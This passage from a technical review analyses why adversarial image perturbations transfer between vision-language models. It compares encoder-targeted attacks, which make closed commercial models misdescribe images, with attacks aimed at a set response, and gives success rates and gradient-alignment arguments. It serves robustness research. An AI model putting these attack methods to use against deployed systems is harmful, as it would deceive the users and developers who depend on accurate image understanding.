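where $J(x)$ describes how the encoder's output changes with each pixel, and $r_k$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that output. Two models with exactly the same encoder share $J(x)$, but $r_k$ also depends on the connector and the language model. Their input gradients can therefore point in very different directions. Both models receive the same altered vectors from the encoder, so if only one responds as the attacker wants, the difference must arise after the encoder.

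Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that images give an attacker so many options that an optimiser can easily find one that works on one model and no other. An attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possibilities, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. But the number of options can't be the whole explanation, because an attacker who may change each value of a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph by up to 16 brightness levels still has about $10^{229{,}000}$ possibilities, and such attacks transfer well between classifiers.

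### Perturbations that reach closed models

Later attacks on commercial models have a different goal. They try to make the model see something else in the picture, for example to describe a photograph of a dog as a photograph of a boat. The attacker chooses a target picture and changes the original so that freely available encoders produce similar vectors for both. In its simplest form, the attack maximises

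$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

where $f$ is the surrogate encoder. Neither a connector nor a language model appears in this objective.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, computed such perturbations on several encoders together. With a budget of 16 brightness levels, the perturbations succeeded on 60% of image pairs against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. An older attack that used a single encoder succeeded on at most 3% against these models. Using several encoders isn't enough, since another attack they compared also used several and succeeded on at most 3%. With a budget of 4 levels, all the attacks were weak.

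In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) match parts of the two pictures as well as the whole. They tested their attack on eleven closed models. The table shows the success rates of their attack and their rerun of Zhao and colleagues' attack on the five most recent models, with 1,000 image pairs for each model.

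| Closed model | Attack of Zhao and colleagues | Attack of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |

An attack counts as successful if another model rates the similarity between the descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture as at least 0.5 out of 1. This standard is looser than requiring one particular label out of a thousand. But accidental matches must be rare, because two older attacks had an average success rate below 1% on six other closed models under the same rule.

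These successes are compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' failures because the attacks have different objectives. A perturbation that makes an encoder represent an image as a boat is useful against any model that has learned to recognise boats, much as features shared between classifiers help attacks transfer between them. A perturbation that produces a set response can rely on how one connector and one language model process unusual vectors, and training doesn't push other models to process them the same way. In terms of the chain rule, an attack on the encoder replaces $r_k$ with a direction that depends only on the encoder and the target picture. For every model that contains the same encoder, this is effectively a white-box attack on that encoder.

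The two groups of experiments also differ in their models, budgets and definitions of success, so isolating the effect of the objective would require running both kinds of attack on the same surrogates and targets.

There is some independent evidence that misperception starts in the encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that adversarially training a whole vision-language model made the model worse on both altered and unaltered images when its starting encoder was an ordinary CLIP encoder. The training helped when the encoder was already robust. They also found that strong random transformations of the image removed much of the effect of attacks computed through the whole model, when the attacker didn't know about the transformations.

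Jia and colleagues' perturbations survived image processing better. Six fixed filters and purification methods reduced their average success rate only from 85.5% to 68.8%. This resembles the pattern in image classifiers, where small image changes disrupt adversarial examples specific to one network but not transferable ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Jia and colleagues optimised their perturbations to withstand changes in brightness and colour, and used different defences.

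### An assumption about gradients across models

Jia and colleagues also give a theorem about transfer, which depends on an explicit assumption about gradients. Let $s_{ij}$ be the surrogate's measure of similarity between part $i$ of the altered picture and part $j$ of the target picture. Let $h$ be the gradient of the closed model's own measure of how well the altered picture matches the target. The assumption is that

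$$h \cdot \nabla s_{ij} = \begin{cases} A + e_{ij} & \text{if the two parts correspond} \\ -B + e_{ij} & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

with $A$ positive, $B$ at least zero, and every deviation $e_{ij}$ no larger than some $\xi$. Making corresponding parts more similar on the surrogate should therefore help on the closed model, apart from these deviations, while making other parts more similar should not. Under this and some further conditions, the theorem shows that one small step of an attack that matches parts by optimal transport (the cheapest way to pair them up) does more on the closed model than one that matches every part equally with every other.

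Nearly perpendicular gradients don't rule this out, because $A$ can be very small. But the theorem requires $\xi$ to be less than half of $A+B$. If all the gradients have the same length, and the cosine is 0.02 for corresponding parts and 0 for the rest, every deviation must be below 0.01. This is plausible if the gradients' entries are independent, because chance cosines are then typically much smaller. If the entries are as strongly correlated as in the earlier example with blocks of pixels, the condition would usually fail.

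Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that the assumption holds for any closed model. Removing the matching of parts lowered average success on six closed models from 85.5% to 69.2%, so the matching helps, but the experiments don't compare it with uniform matching, as the theorem does. The theorem also covers a simpler kind of transport than the full attack uses.

### Models with common ancestors

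Attacks may transfer between vision-language models partly because some of these models contain the same image encoder. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder, and BLIP-2 uses a related one, EVA-CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have their own encoders. Outsiders generally don't know which encoder a closed model uses.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on shopping agents, reports a small test that it calls preliminary. Its perturbations succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Perturbations therefore seem to transfer much better between related encoders, but they keep about half their effect on encoders from other families.

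The same paper reports attacks on GPT-4o with different sets of surrogates. The success rate was 13% or 16% with one surrogate, 41% with two, and only 45% with four. The formula for averaging independent gradients doesn't predict that the cosine would level off so early. The third and fourth models may have been too similar to the first two to help much, but the success rate may also level off while the cosine is still rising.

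Developers create many more related models when they fine-tune public models for new tasks. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports over 20,000 comparisons between image classifiers fine-tuned from public networks. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, describes 352 classifiers from 21 families, made with four fine-tuning methods and four datasets. Attacks computed on the public network alone were nearly as effective as white-box attacks, and as effective as attacks by someone who knew all the details of how the target had been fine-tuned but not its weights.

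Gradient measurements are consistent with this result. Jalwana and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of one VGG-16 had far more similar gradients than separately trained networks do. For language models, the only evidence comes from attack transfer. *One Leak Away* (2025) found moderate but consistent transfer between five models fine-tuned from one base model.

Models can also be related through their training data and objective without inheriting any weights. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that an earlier attack, computed on a CLIP model with a transformer encoder, succeeded 81% to 84% of the time on a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. The attack succeeded only 52% to 62% of the time on ALBEF and TCL, which also use transformers but are outside the CLIP family. In this comparison, family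 mattered more than architecture, unless the convolutional model is simply easier to fool.

### Inputs and internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a general explanation for why some attacks transfer and others don't. All models receive the same kind of input, but each has its own internal representations. Attacks on the input can therefore transfer, while attacks on the representations transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

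They first prove this for a simple pair of networks. The first computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. Their outputs are the same for every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. But adding $\delta$ to each representation changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

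Reordering neurons is enough to make two networks respond differently to the same change in their first neuron's value. Suppose one network has two neurons with output weights 3 and 1, and the other has the same neurons in the opposite order. Lowering the first neuron's value by 1 reduces the first network's output by 3 and the second's by 1.

If $Q$ is a random rotation and the attacker takes the best L2 step on one network, the share of the effect that reaches the other is the cosine between $w$ and $Qw$. With $H$ neurons, its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{H}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 neurons. (Gupta and colleagues write that the effect shrinks exponentially as $H$ grows, but by their own formula its average size falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$. The probability of any fixed level of transfer is what falls exponentially.)

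The proof is more informative about representations than about inputs. Two networks that compute the same function have identical input gradients, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly between them. The proof doesn't explain why attacks also transfer between separately trained classifiers, whose input gradients are nearly perpendicular.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They computed a single perturbation shared by 20 images and applied it either to the pixels or to the network's internal activations. The pixel perturbations worked almost as well on unseen networks as on the attacked ones. The activation perturbations transferred much less, though somewhat better at the first layer tested than at later ones. The smallest budget let each value change by up to 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 64 brightness levels, or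 about eight times a common budget for CIFAR-10, so the pixel results may overstate how well ordinary attacks transfer.

Language models showed the same pattern. An attack on the embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals, rarely transferred to independently developed models but did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model. The average cosine similarity between the representations of any two of those versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

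Gupta and colleagues also compared the models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when two models arrange a set of inputs in a similar pattern. The score was above 0.99 for the related versions, but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA doesn't change when one representation is rotated, but in the proof such a rotation prevents transfer, so a high score is poor evidence that an internal attack will transfer. The same caution applies to *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which uses CKA to compare CLIP surrogates with two vision-language models and concludes that they share high-level structure. Shared structure may well help an attack on the pixels, but the score doesn't show that the models' gradients agree.

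To explain the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues observed, Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of a vision-language model and that an image acts more like a change to the model's internal representations. No two of the models they compared represented images similarly after the connector. Optimised text did transfer between such models, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. There was some sign that it transferred better when the language model was the same.

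The successful attacks on closed models are evidence against this as a general rule about images, because they too change only pixels, yet they transfer between models with different encoders and connectors. The distinction works better if it is based on what a perturbation changes. Adding features of a boat changes something that many models have learned to represent, each in its own way, whereas pushing the connector's output towards an arbitrary point changes something that only one model processes in that way.

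### Which gradients researchers have measured

Researchers have measured nearly perpendicular input gradients between independently trained image classifiers. It is still a conjecture that this also holds for large models, because none of these results includes a cosine between the input gradients of two separately trained language or vision-language models.

| Work | What it compared | Gradients of different models? |
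|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Losses and attack success | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Representations, by cosine and CKA | No |
| *One Attack to Fool Them All* | Representations, by CKA | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Surrogate gradients for different crops of an image | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Attack success | Assumed, not measured |

Zhao and colleagues set out to improve an attack that uses a random crop of the image at each step. They found that the gradients of successive steps had a cosine of almost zero, even where the crops overlapped. When they varied only the crop of the original image, the cosine fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped below 80%. They attribute this mainly to the fixed patches of vision transformers, because a small shift changes the content of every patch. A ResNet-50's gradient stayed much more consistent. Averaging over crops and using steadier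 target images raised the cosine between successive steps to about 0.2 and made the attack more successful on closed models.

This finding about the surrogate's smoothness fits the idea that averaging removes detail that other models don't share, but it doesn't show the angle between the surrogate's gradient and a target's. Outsiders can't compute that angle directly for closed models, but they could for open ones, including the six open vision-language models that Jia and colleagues attacked with an average success rate of 86.3%. Measuring the cosine of the angle on those models, once for an encoder's objective and once for the objective of producing a set response, would test both Jia and colleagues' assumption and the explanation that the objective decides whether an attack transfers.
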